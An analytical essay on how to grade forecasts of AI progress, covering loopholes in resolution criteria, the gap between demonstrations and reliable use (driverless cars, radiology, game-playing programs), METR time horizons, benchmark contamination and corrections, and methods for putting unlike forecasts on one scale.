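Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a separate prediction market on whether the Metaculus criteria are adequate. It will resolve as no if its author feels comfortable calling the AI that resolves the Metaculus question an AGI. The market put the chance that the criteria were too weak at 76%. Forecasting this in advance is better than deciding whether the criteria matter only after seeing who was right, but the answer still depends on one person's opinion.

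Scoring a forecast by its literal wording gives credit even when a machine meets the criterion through a loophole. In 1984 a publisher released a book of prose and poetry by a simple program called Racter, and *Toward Better AI Milestones* notes that the book was interesting only because a computer had written it. Anyone who had predicted that a computer would write a published book within a few years would have been right without foreseeing machines that write well.

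Scoring forecasts by a question's detailed conditions also penalizes people who answer only its title. Someone who expects AI to do all office work by 2028 should still give a later date on the general AI question if they doubt that anybody will have tested an AI on assembling a model Ferrari by then. Nobody knows how many of the question's 1,900 forecasters considered this condition, so their median is hard to use as a forecast of AGI, even if it scores well.

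## A laboratory demonstration or reliable use

AI systems usually reach a milestone in stages that can be years apart, and many forecasts don't specify which stage they mean. In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience the company's self-driving cars within five years. Five years later, a few hundred families in Arizona could apply for free rides with an employee at the wheel, and nobody could buy a driverless car. Whether Brin's forecast was correct depends on which stage it is scored against.

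There are at least six candidates:

- A laboratory could do it if it tried.
- Somebody has shown it once, under favourable conditions.
- Others have repeated it.
- It is reliable enough to run without supervision.
- Somebody sells it.
- Many people use it.

In AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers, a task is feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could manage it within a year. This is close to the standard of a laboratory demonstration, but nobody can observe the date when a task becomes feasible. A demonstration proves that the task was feasible by then, while the lack of one may only mean that nobody had seriously tried, as with Go before DeepMind. A claim that a task is already feasible is therefore very hard to disprove.

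The stages don't always come in this order. Companies often sell a system long before it can run unsupervised, because the customer or an employee can check its work.

### Driverless cars

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the pedals. In 2007 six vehicles with nobody inside finished a US Defense Department race through mock city streets on a closed air base. Google started its own self-driving project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo. If Brin's deadline is read as five years, it fell in September 2017.

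| Criterion | When driverless cars met it | Compared with Brin's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Shown once | October 2015, when a blind man rode alone through Austin | Two years early |
| Sold | December 2018, when Waymo began charging for rides around Phoenix, mostly with a safety driver | One year late |
| Runs unsupervised | October 2020, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area | Three years late |
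| Repeated by others | 2022, when Cruise in San Francisco and Baidu in two Chinese cities opened driverless rides to the public | Five years late |
| Widely used | Not by November 2026 | At least nine years late |

Brin said "ordinary people", which suggests he meant a public service, so the fairest verdict is probably that his forecast was three years late. Other company promises were not met on any reading. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla first offered public robotaxi rides in June 2025, in Austin, with an employee in the passenger seat.

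By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). That is a real business but a tiny share of driving. Waymo's cars had covered about 271 million driverless miles by the middle of the year, a distance Americans together drive in about 45 minutes.

Waymo's cars were fairly safe over those miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports the company's own comparison with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) summarises an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At Waymo's rate, a car averages about 780,000 miles between crashes.

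On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. The regulator said that cars had kept driving into work zones despite an earlier restriction and the fixes that followed similar incidents in May (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The order covered only California, but Waymo extended the pause to its other markets. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

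A forecast that driverless taxis would work unsupervised on American roads by 2026 is correct for many city streets and doubtful for freeways. The crash rate isn't enough to score the forecast, because a car can have few crashes on average and still handle one rare situation badly enough for a regulator to stop it.

### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists combined career advice with a forecast. AI Forecast Ledger quotes him as saying "People should stop training radiologists now", because it was "just completely obvious" that within five years deep learning was "going to do better than radiologists". In the recording he then adds that it might take ten years, which most retellings leave out.

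Hinton's forecast itself is about performance, and early evidence seemed to support it. In November 2017 a Stanford group announced CheXNet, a neural network that scored higher than the average of four radiologists at detecting pneumonia in 420 chest X-rays. The radiologists saw neither the patients' histories nor their earlier scans, which they would normally use. In January 2020 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their system had outperformed all six radiologists in a test on 500 mammograms. A grader who accepts one narrow test under laboratory conditions could conclude that Hinton's forecast came true at least a year early.

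Such results were harder to repeat elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to find pneumonia in X-rays from some hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others. Accuracy was significantly lower at the outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. This was partly because the networks could recognise which hospital an image came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others.

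The evidence from real clinics mostly concerns AI working alongside radiologists. A Swedish trial of breast screening, which reported its first results in 2023, randomly assigned about 80,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software picked out the low-risk scans, which only one radiologist read. Screening detected 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do in the AI group. This is strong evidence that the software was useful, but a radiologist still looked at every scan.

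Radiology software has begun to work unsupervised on the easiest cases. In 2022 a Lithuanian company, Oxipit, got European approval for software that reports by itself on chest X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence, and passes the rest to a radiologist. By then companies had been selling AI tools for radiology for about five years.

The number of US radiologists rose after Hinton gave his advice in 2016, which is why AI Forecast Ledger recorded a miss. In 2025, US training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology. A medical student who had followed the advice in 2016 would have given up a well-paid job in a field short of staff. The number of radiologists could rise even if software read scans better than they do, because demand for scans may grow, and radiologists also talk to doctors and patients, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for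 the diagnosis.

In 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is the "right but early" defence, though the recording gives some support to the narrower reading. On that reading, he was right about some tests within five years but wrong about the whole job of interpreting scans, and his advice was bad either way.

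### StarCraft and poker

Forecasts about games should be easier to score, because a game-playing program doesn't have to be sold or relied on to treat patients. If the milestone is "beat the best humans", one match can settle it, provided the opponents are the best players and the match is the normal game. Two systems from 2019 show that these conditions can still be disputed.

AlphaStar is DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources and command armies in real time. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. All ten games used the same map and only one of the game's three races, which TLO did not normally play. The program could also see everything visible on the map at once, whereas people have to move a camera around. In January 2019 MaNa beat a version that had to use a camera.

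DeepMind answered most of these complaints in a *Nature* paper that October. The new version used a camera view, had a limit on how fast it could act, played all three races and met opponents anonymously on the public ranking system. It placed above 99.8% of ranked human players, but the best humans were in the remaining 0.2%. DeepMind never staged a formal match against the top-ranked player under those rules, as it had with Ke Jie in Go. AlphaStar therefore met the "beat professionals" criterion in 2018, under favourable conditions, but never clearly met the "beat the best" criterion.

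Pluribus has a better claim. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built it to play six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker, and reported the results in *Science* in July 2019. It played 10,000 hands against groups of five drawn from 13 professionals, who had each won at least $1 million at poker. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, with a standard error of 25 thousandths. If it had been only as good as its opponents, luck would have produced a result at least that good about 3% of the time.

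When Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player poker in 2019, every player started each hand with the same number of chips. This removed some of the luck and made the result easier to measure, but it also removed a skill that matters in tournaments, where players have to adapt as their stacks grow and shrink. The result fulfills a forecast that AI would beat top professionals at six-player poker, but not a forecast that AI would win the World Series of Poker, which is a tournament.

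Neither program became a product, but that doesn't matter when judging how well machines can play. A rule that counts only widespread use would therefore give absurd results for forecasts about games.

### Success half the time and success four times in five

Outside games, the hardest stage to date is usually reliability. METR's time horizons are the best-known attempt to put numbers on it, for software tasks at least. METR times skilled people on each task, has an AI system attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for the system's chance of success *p* on a task that takes people a time *t*. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it:

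$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve passes 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it passes 80%. The flatter the curve (the smaller β is), the further apart the two horizons are. METR (2026) has tried to correct the common misreading that a horizon is how long a system can work alone. When AI systems succeed, they usually finish much faster than people.

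The latest model with both figures is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that draws on METR's data file, gives it a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours. The 95% intervals are wide, at 8.5 to 55.1 hours and 1.6 to 6.7 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Stronger models have come out since, but *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) notes that METR no longer actively updates the series.

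The date of a capability milestone depends on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%. On METR's current tasks, the first model to pass three hours at 50% success was GPT-5, in August 2025. The first to do so at 80% was the early Mythos Preview, eight months later. For one-hour tasks the gap was about ten months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost exactly at the 50% threshold in February 2025, and GPT-5.2 passed the 80% threshold that December. Someone who predicted in early 2025 that AI would handle three-hour programming tasks by the end of the year was therefore right if 50% success counts, but wrong if 80% is required.

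The trend gives a similar answer. If horizons double every *D* days, the lag between the two dates should be about

$$D \times \log_2\frac{h_{50}}{h_{80}}$$

With the current doubling time of 129 days and the Mythos figures, the lag between 50% and 80% success on tasks of the same length is about 320 days, or ten and a half months. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from the performance of AI models, puts the frontier at about two hours for 50% success and 40 minutes for 80%, with a doubling time of around six months. Those figures imply a lag of nine and a half months.

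The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be somewhat smaller than this. METR (2026) reviewed its modelling choices and found that most reasonable alternatives lower the recent 50% horizons and often raise the 80% ones. The same ratio between task lengths can also reflect different gaps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

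A lag of less than a year seems short compared with the long wait for driverless cars, but an 80% success rate is a low standard for unsupervised use. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the curve fitted to the Mythos Preview held at that level, the model's 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes. This extrapolation isn't a measurement, but it gives an idea of how far a 17-hour headline figure is from dependable work.

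A 50% success rate is also more useful than it sounds if the failures are predictable. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who can learn which tasks are in the first third can rely on GPT-5 for them.

### Why long jobs need reliable steps

Suppose a job consists of *n* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the job. The job then succeeds with probability $p^n$. With 20 steps at 95% each, that is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%. Raising each step to 99% brings the job to 82%. For the job to succeed 99% of the time, each step must succeed 99.95% of the time.

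A demonstration can come long before a usable product, because a laboratory can run a job three times and show only the run that succeeded. Usefulness can also arrive suddenly. Raising the success rate from 95% to 99% per step looks like a small gain on a benchmark of single steps, but it can turn a system that usually fails at a job with many steps into one that usually completes it.

Real steps are seldom independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the risk of failure rises as a run goes on, so the formula can overestimate success. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which earlier mistakes made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first, but one reasoning model's accuracy was still fairly stable at the hundredth turn.

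Systems can also catch their own mistakes. If an agent notices every failed step and gets one more try at it, the failure rate per step falls from 5% to 0.25%, and the 20-step job succeeds 95% of the time. Programs come with tests that show when something has broken, which is probably one reason AI agents became useful to programmers before they became useful to travel agents. Retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as when a car drives into a construction site.

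### Which stage matters

Some people hold that a capability forecast is about what AI can do, so a demonstration is enough to show whether it was right. Whether anyone sells the system depends on prices, laws, insurance and habit, and a forecaster who understood the technology perfectly could get all of those wrong. Waiting for wide use could also mean recognizing dangerous capabilities too late. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Ajeya Cotra argues that replacing every job will take a long time because the most cautious users will slow it down, but that they won't delay the first dangerous uses. She worries in particular that AI companies could use AI mainly to build better AI, with little visible effect elsewhere until late.

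Her argument is strongest where failures have little consequence. An attacker whose AI breaks into a computer network one time in ten, and who can make fifty independent attempts, has a 99.5% chance of getting in at least once, so for that purpose a single demonstration is close to reliable use.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in AI methods from the development of products that use them and from the spread of those products, which they expect to be slow. In the conversation with Cotra, Narayanan argues that systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside organisations, and that this limits the pace of progress. He wants to measure reliability separately from capability. He also thinks that where agents work depends largely on how serious their mistakes are. A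 research assistant that drafts a report can be useful despite its errors, but an agent that buys the wrong thing can't.

Narayanan admits that his speed limit is too loosely defined for a question on a forecasting site, and proposes testing it against a collection of indicators. He names evidence that would change his mind, such as an agent that could shop reliably, even if it were slow and too expensive to sell. Driverless cars and radiology fit his view well, but METR's figures fit it less well because they show reliability on software tasks improving about as fast as the headline capability.

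The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, says that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". Revenue is the main evidence against the second half of that claim, because customers don't usually increase their spending nearly fivefold on something that is only impressive. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew from roughly $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion during 2025, almost twice what the median forecaster in AI Digest's survey had expected.

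Programmers' habits changed just as quickly. *The Customer Is the Builder* counted 16.46 million public code changes credited to an AI tool in September 2026, about twenty times as many as a year earlier. Such credits are optional, however, and the count includes duplicates. Companies as a whole kept buying commercial software over the same period, so the extra code had not obviously replaced it.

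AI revenue can grow fast even if the systems are unreliable, because most customers so far have bought AI to help people who check its results. A programmer can benefit from an agent that fails one time in five if spotting the failure takes a minute. But a taxi company saves little on drivers if someone has to watch every self-driving car. Revenue is therefore good evidence that AI has quickly become useful, but much weaker evidence that it can work unsupervised.

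## Benchmarks that leak, change version or go unreported

Many recent forecasts avoid arguments about demonstrations and products by predicting a benchmark score, such as "AI will reach 90% on this test by December". But as Costa's formula implies, a change in the test or in how someone runs it can turn a good forecast into a bad one.

OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored about 25% on FrontierMath, but Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, got 18.7% at best. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have run the model with more powerful supporting software, allowed it more computation or used a different set of problems (180 rather than Epoch's 290). According to Epoch AI, forecasters in AI Digest's 2025 survey saw OpenAI's figure as the starting point, but the final result of 40.7% came from Epoch's own tests. Scores rose that year by about 16 points measured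 from OpenAI's figure, or 22 measured from Epoch's.

Epoch also changed its procedure during the year. In November 2025 it raised the limit on how much text a model could read and write per problem tenfold, because models were increasingly hitting it. Network faults can affect a score too. In July 2025 the model Grok 4 solved one of the 48 problems in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level, for a score of 2%. Connection errors had interrupted eight of the other problems, and Epoch generally had to mark those wrong.

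### How test questions get into training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which raises the model's score without improving the ability being tested. AI companies train models on web text that includes public tests and the papers and forum posts that discuss them. Even a little exposure may be enough to affect results. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes experiments that added copies of a test to the training data of small models. A single copy pushed their prediction error on the test below the lowest level expected from training on uncontaminated data. The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

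One way to detect contamination is to write a new test of the same difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand arithmetic problems to match GSM8K, a popular public set of school-level word problems. They kept the new set, GSM1k, private. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, and the gap tended to be larger for models that could more easily reproduce the GSM8K problems. The best models of the time scored about the same or only slightly lower on GSM1k, so memorization didn't explain their high scores.

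Test makers can also hold back some questions and compare scores on the public and private sets. A third method is to compare a model's scores on questions written before and after the date its training data ends. A sudden drop at that date suggests contamination, although the later questions may just be harder.

Other methods look for memorization directly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. One experiment hid parts of the questions, such as a wrong answer option, and asked the model to fill them in. Nobody can deduce the exact wording of a wrong option from the question, so a model that reproduces it has probably seen it before. The method flagged 72.5% of the sampled questions on average, far more than guessing would. This figure probably overstates how much the models had memorized, because it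 includes partial matches. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rate of partial matches but recalled nothing exactly in a stricter check. Most of the models lost accuracy on reworded questions, which is better evidence that memorization had raised their scores.

A model might also pass the hidden-option test because it is good at inventing plausible wrong answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that three leading models from early 2026 guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated questions than on established benchmarks. This makes that explanation less likely, because models that were only good at inventing wrong answers should have done similarly well on the new questions.

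### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of contamination is SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of AI programming for about a year and a half. It has 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. A model receives a bug report and the unfixed code, then has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. The original fixes have always been public.

*Cross-Context Verification* (2026) summarises a 2024 study in which 32.67% of successful fixes involved a solution already given in the bug report or its comments. In a 2025 study, models could name the file that needed changing up to 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for files from outside the benchmark. The second figure is needed as a baseline because models can often guess a file's name from the description of a bug.

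OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini needed only a task's ID number. Because GPT-5 could see the answers and might have revealed them, another model checked for leaks. OpenAI was not a neutral auditor, since a rival's model held the top score, but it published example conversations and reported the same problem in its own model.

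These results prove that the models had seen some of the tasks. The effect on their scores is harder to determine. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't requested in the bug report, but the model's reasoning included the fact that the project had added it in a later release. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 tasks from memory, this added 6.2 points to its score.

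The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was a test that rejected correct fixes for not matching some detail of the original fix, such as the name of a function. Other tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. The roughly 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't memorized their solutions might never score much above 84%.

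This affects how to judge AI Digest's forecasters, whose median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%. The actual result was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had held the score down, because other analyses had found errors in only 5–10% of tasks and models had collectively solved 87%. But if models solved some faulty tasks from memory, the 87% is weak evidence of what they could have done without it. The forecasters may have overestimated the quality of the tests more than the progress of AI.

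OpenAI now recommends another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic checked three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorization and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores for Claude Opus 4.7. Excluding these tasks is more honest, but it makes the scores hard to compare with a forecast about the full set.

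### When contamination changes the verdict

Suppose a model can solve a share *s* of a test's questions by skill and has memorized a share *c* of the answers. If the memorized questions are no easier or harder than the rest, its score is

$$s + c(1-s)$$

A model that can solve 60% of the questions and has memorized 20% of the answers scores 68%. A forecast that AI would reach 65% by then counts as correct, even though the model could solve only 60% without the memorized answers. Contamination therefore favours people who predicted fast progress. It wouldn't change whether a forecast of 55% or 75% was correct, however. The effect also shrinks near the top of the scale. With the same share of memorized answers, a model that can solve 90% of the questions scores only 92%.

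Contamination doesn't matter if the forecast was about the published score. Some of AI Digest's forecasters expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because companies were optimizing their models for it. If a company trains on a test, a forecaster who predicted that deserves credit. Contamination also doesn't matter much in contests against live opponents, such as the poker match that Pluribus won, because a system can't memorize a live opponent's play in advance.

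### Errors and new versions

Faulty questions usually lower the scores of good models. In December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado reported the results of giving 5,406 MMLU questions to twelve models. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong answer in the official key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Those errors account for 1.2 percentage points of the score. They hardly matter if the forecast score is 60%, but they could determine whether a model ever reaches a forecast score of 99%.

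FrontierMath had far more errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch released a second version that dealt with errors in 42% of the original 350 problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, leaving 43, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked much the same as before but all scored higher. Earlier forecasts of which company would lead could still be graded fairly, but earlier forecasts of a percentage score were about a different version of the test.

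If every error made a right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 58% on the old version. Todd forecast a score of 97% for 2030, and describes the 94% that AI reached by September 2026 as more than three years early. Such a score was probably impossible on the version that existed when he made the forecast. His forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was too low on either version.

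Smaller corrections can change results too. In January 2026 Epoch found a grading error in one Tier 4 problem and a wording error in another, and adjusted the scores of models it had already tested. Each problem was worth about two points, so a question about the best score at the end of 2025 could have had a different answer on January 1 than a month later.

The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that by September 2026 at least one AI system had solved each problem in FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between systems. Forecasts about further progress in mathematics need a harder test.

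### Costa's audit of the public record

Fabricio Costa tried to forecast AI milestones from public data but concluded that the data couldn't support the analysis he wanted. He then audited the record as it stood on 12 August 2026, using 62 AI systems that he selected.

Many forecasts assume that systems trained with more computation can do longer or harder tasks. To test this, a researcher needs both the training computation and the measured ability of the same systems. Only seven of the 62 systems in the sample had both an estimate of training computation and a METR time horizon. All 35 systems with publicly downloadable weights had a computation estimate, but none had a time horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 26 had a time horizon, but 19 had no computation estimate, including all those released in 2026.

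The measurements also came from few sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's record, 52 (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa doesn't mean this as a criticism of METR, and the percentage describes his own collection rather than the whole field. But because those 52 results share one set of tasks, they aren't independent confirmations, and if the tasks are biased for or against AI systems, the bias will affect most of the record.

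In January 2026, METR changed its time-horizon scale by introducing a new set of tasks and new testing software, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured (METR, 2026). Costa compared seven systems on both scales and found that each doubling of the time horizon on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (a slope of 1.206).

The new scale therefore stretches the distance between weak and strong systems. If one system's horizon is eight times as long as another's on the old scale (three doublings), it is about 12 times as long on the new one (about 3.6 doublings). A trend that doubled every seven months on the old scale would appear to double every 5.8 months on the new one, even though the systems were the same. Multiplying all the old forecasts by the same number would convert them only if the slope were exactly 1, and it is steeper.

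Seven systems are too few to give a precise figure. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the factor of 12 could be anywhere from about 8 to 18. The change matters less for any single system, since most of METR's new estimates fell within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones.

METR made another correction soon afterwards. A mistake in its statistical model had made recent systems look better than they were. METR reports that fixing it shortened their 50% time horizons by up to 20%, with smaller changes for earlier systems. At the 129-day doubling time used above, a 20% reduction is about six weeks of progress. A forecast of the horizon for a particular month could therefore be scored as a hit or a miss depending on whether the grader looked up the figure before or after the correction.

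### Missing and late results

A clear benchmark question may still have no proper answer at its deadline if the leading models haven't been fully tested. AI Digest's 2025 survey asked for the best score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, by the end of the year. On each task, the starting code scores 0 and a reference solution by human experts scores 1. The organisers resolved the question at 1.13, close to the median forecast of 1.1. But that score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which Epoch AI thinks might have done better.

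The wording mattered because a prediction-market version of the question, Mantic's *What will be the best normalized score achieved on the original 7*, specified all seven tasks and offered ranges of scores to bet on. Gemini's score on all seven would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.61 on the missing two (the best overall average a year earlier), and 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5 on them. Bets on any of three ranges could therefore have been right.

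The survey also asked about OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document. The organisers first recorded a result of 66.3%, then raised it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the forecasters' error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the lower figure and describes it as within six points of human performance, a gap that the higher figure closes.

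Neither figure is strictly comparable with the 24.5% that forecasters saw as the starting point. OSWorld's developers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and have updated 10% of the instructions since then. Tasks can also change without anyone editing the benchmark, because 10% of them use live data from the web.

Companies also choose which results to announce. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, which makes the success rate impossible to know. Their benchmark consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were unsolved in August 2026. They gave each of five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, and the other four scored 0%.

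An announcement is enough to resolve a forecast that AI will solve a famous problem by a certain date, but resolving a forecast of AI's success rate requires a count of all the attempts. Contamination is still a concern with unsolved problems, because the published literature may already contain most of a solution.

Graders may soon find it easier to check whether a benchmark is sound. Stewart (2026) announced in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch had begun publishing reviews of benchmarks' quality. These reviews will help most with forecasts that haven't resolved yet, because the original tests for older forecasts may no longer exist.

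### Why 20 points can be a large miss or a small one

Even with a perfect benchmark, it isn't obvious how to compare the sizes of two misses. Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he hadn't fully appreciated that, on a log curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, since both are doublings. He had been treating the rise from 2% to 4% more like one from 10% to 12%.

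Doublings don't work near the top of a scale, since a score of 70% can't double. A common alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. For a score *p* it is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table compares three forecasts that were each 20 points too low.

| Forecast | Result | Ratio of successes to failures rises by a factor of | Miss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
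| 5% | 25% | 6.3 | 1.85 |
| 45% | 65% | 2.3 | 0.82 |
| 70% | 90% | 3.9 | 1.35 |

By this measure, the miss on the 5% forecast is more than twice as large as the miss on the 45% forecast, and about a third larger than the miss on the 70% forecast. The first forecaster expected AI to solve one problem in 20, and it solved one in four. The third expected it to fail on 30% of problems, and it failed on only 10%. If the result had instead been 20 points below the 70% forecast, at 50%, the miss would be only 0.85.

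At the low end, log-odds roughly match Todd's view. A rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71 in log-odds, close to the 0.81 for a rise from 10% to 20% and well above the 0.20 for a rise from 10% to 12%. Progress that looks negligible in percentage points can be quite fast on this scale.

Faulty questions also distort this comparison. If the best AI system at the end of 2025 got no credit on FrontierMath's faulty problems, its 40.7% on the full test would be about 70% on the sound ones. A scorer who places the result in the middle of the scale, where a 20-point difference matters least, may be placing it much too low.

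Log-odds are still only one possible scale. They describe a system's chance of answering the test's questions correctly, which is related to its ability but isn't the same thing. Benchmarks are fairly good at ranking systems but much worse at measuring how far apart their abilities are. Similarly, a student who gets six out of ten in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but it would be odd to call the first student 50% better.

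In his audit, Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The differences between systems were about 31% larger on MMLU-Pro in percentage points, but almost the same on both tests in log-odds. Six systems are too few to establish which scale describes the differences better, and MMLU-Pro changed the questions as well as making them harder.

Time horizons have the same difficulty, even though they are measured in minutes. METR estimated a time horizon at 50% success of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for the next Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. In minutes, that increase was larger than all the progress AI had made before it, but it was 1.3 doublings. A forecaster who expected no improvement on Opus 4.5 was wrong on either scale, but the error looks historically large only in minutes.

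## Putting unlike forecasts on one scale

Suppose four forecasts of a milestone are made at the same time, and the milestone arrives five and a half years later. One forecaster gave it a 40% chance within five years, and another gave a range of dates. A survey reported a median of ten years, and a scenario had it happening after four years. It isn't obvious which forecast was best, because a probability can't be scored the same way as a date.

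A scorer can compare unlike forecasts by turning each one into a curve that gives, for every date, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. Most forecasts supply only one or two points on this curve, so the scorer has to fill in the rest.

### One conversion, worked through

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers when various tasks would become feasible. For writing good Python code, the median answers were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts six and a half years later and judged that AI could write good Python code. Because the survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could do it within a year, he read the forecasts at 5.5 years.

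The survey gave no probability for 5.5 years. Levermore rounded down to the last stated probability whose date had passed, which was 10%. A straight line between the first two points gives a much higher figure:

$$10\% + 40\% \times \frac{5.5-3}{10-3} \approx 24\%$$

A smooth curve is another option. Engineers often use the Weibull curve for the time until a part fails:

$$F(t) = 1 - e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

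With λ = 12.2 years and k = 1.62, this curve comes within two percentage points of all three survey answers and gives 24% at 5.5 years. A log-normal curve, which has a longer tail of late dates, misses the middle answer by nine points and gives 29% at 5.5 years.

| Method | Probability at 5.5 years | Squared error, since it happened | Squared error if it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding down | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
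| Straight line | 24% | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| Weibull curve | 24% | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| Log-normal curve | 29% | 0.51 | 0.08 |

Rounding down matters much more here than the choice between a line and a curve. Levermore acknowledged that rounding down was unfair to the researchers. On a milestone like this one, it worsens their score by 0.24 if the milestone happens and improves it by 0.05 if it doesn't, so it worsens their average score if more than about one in six such milestones happen.

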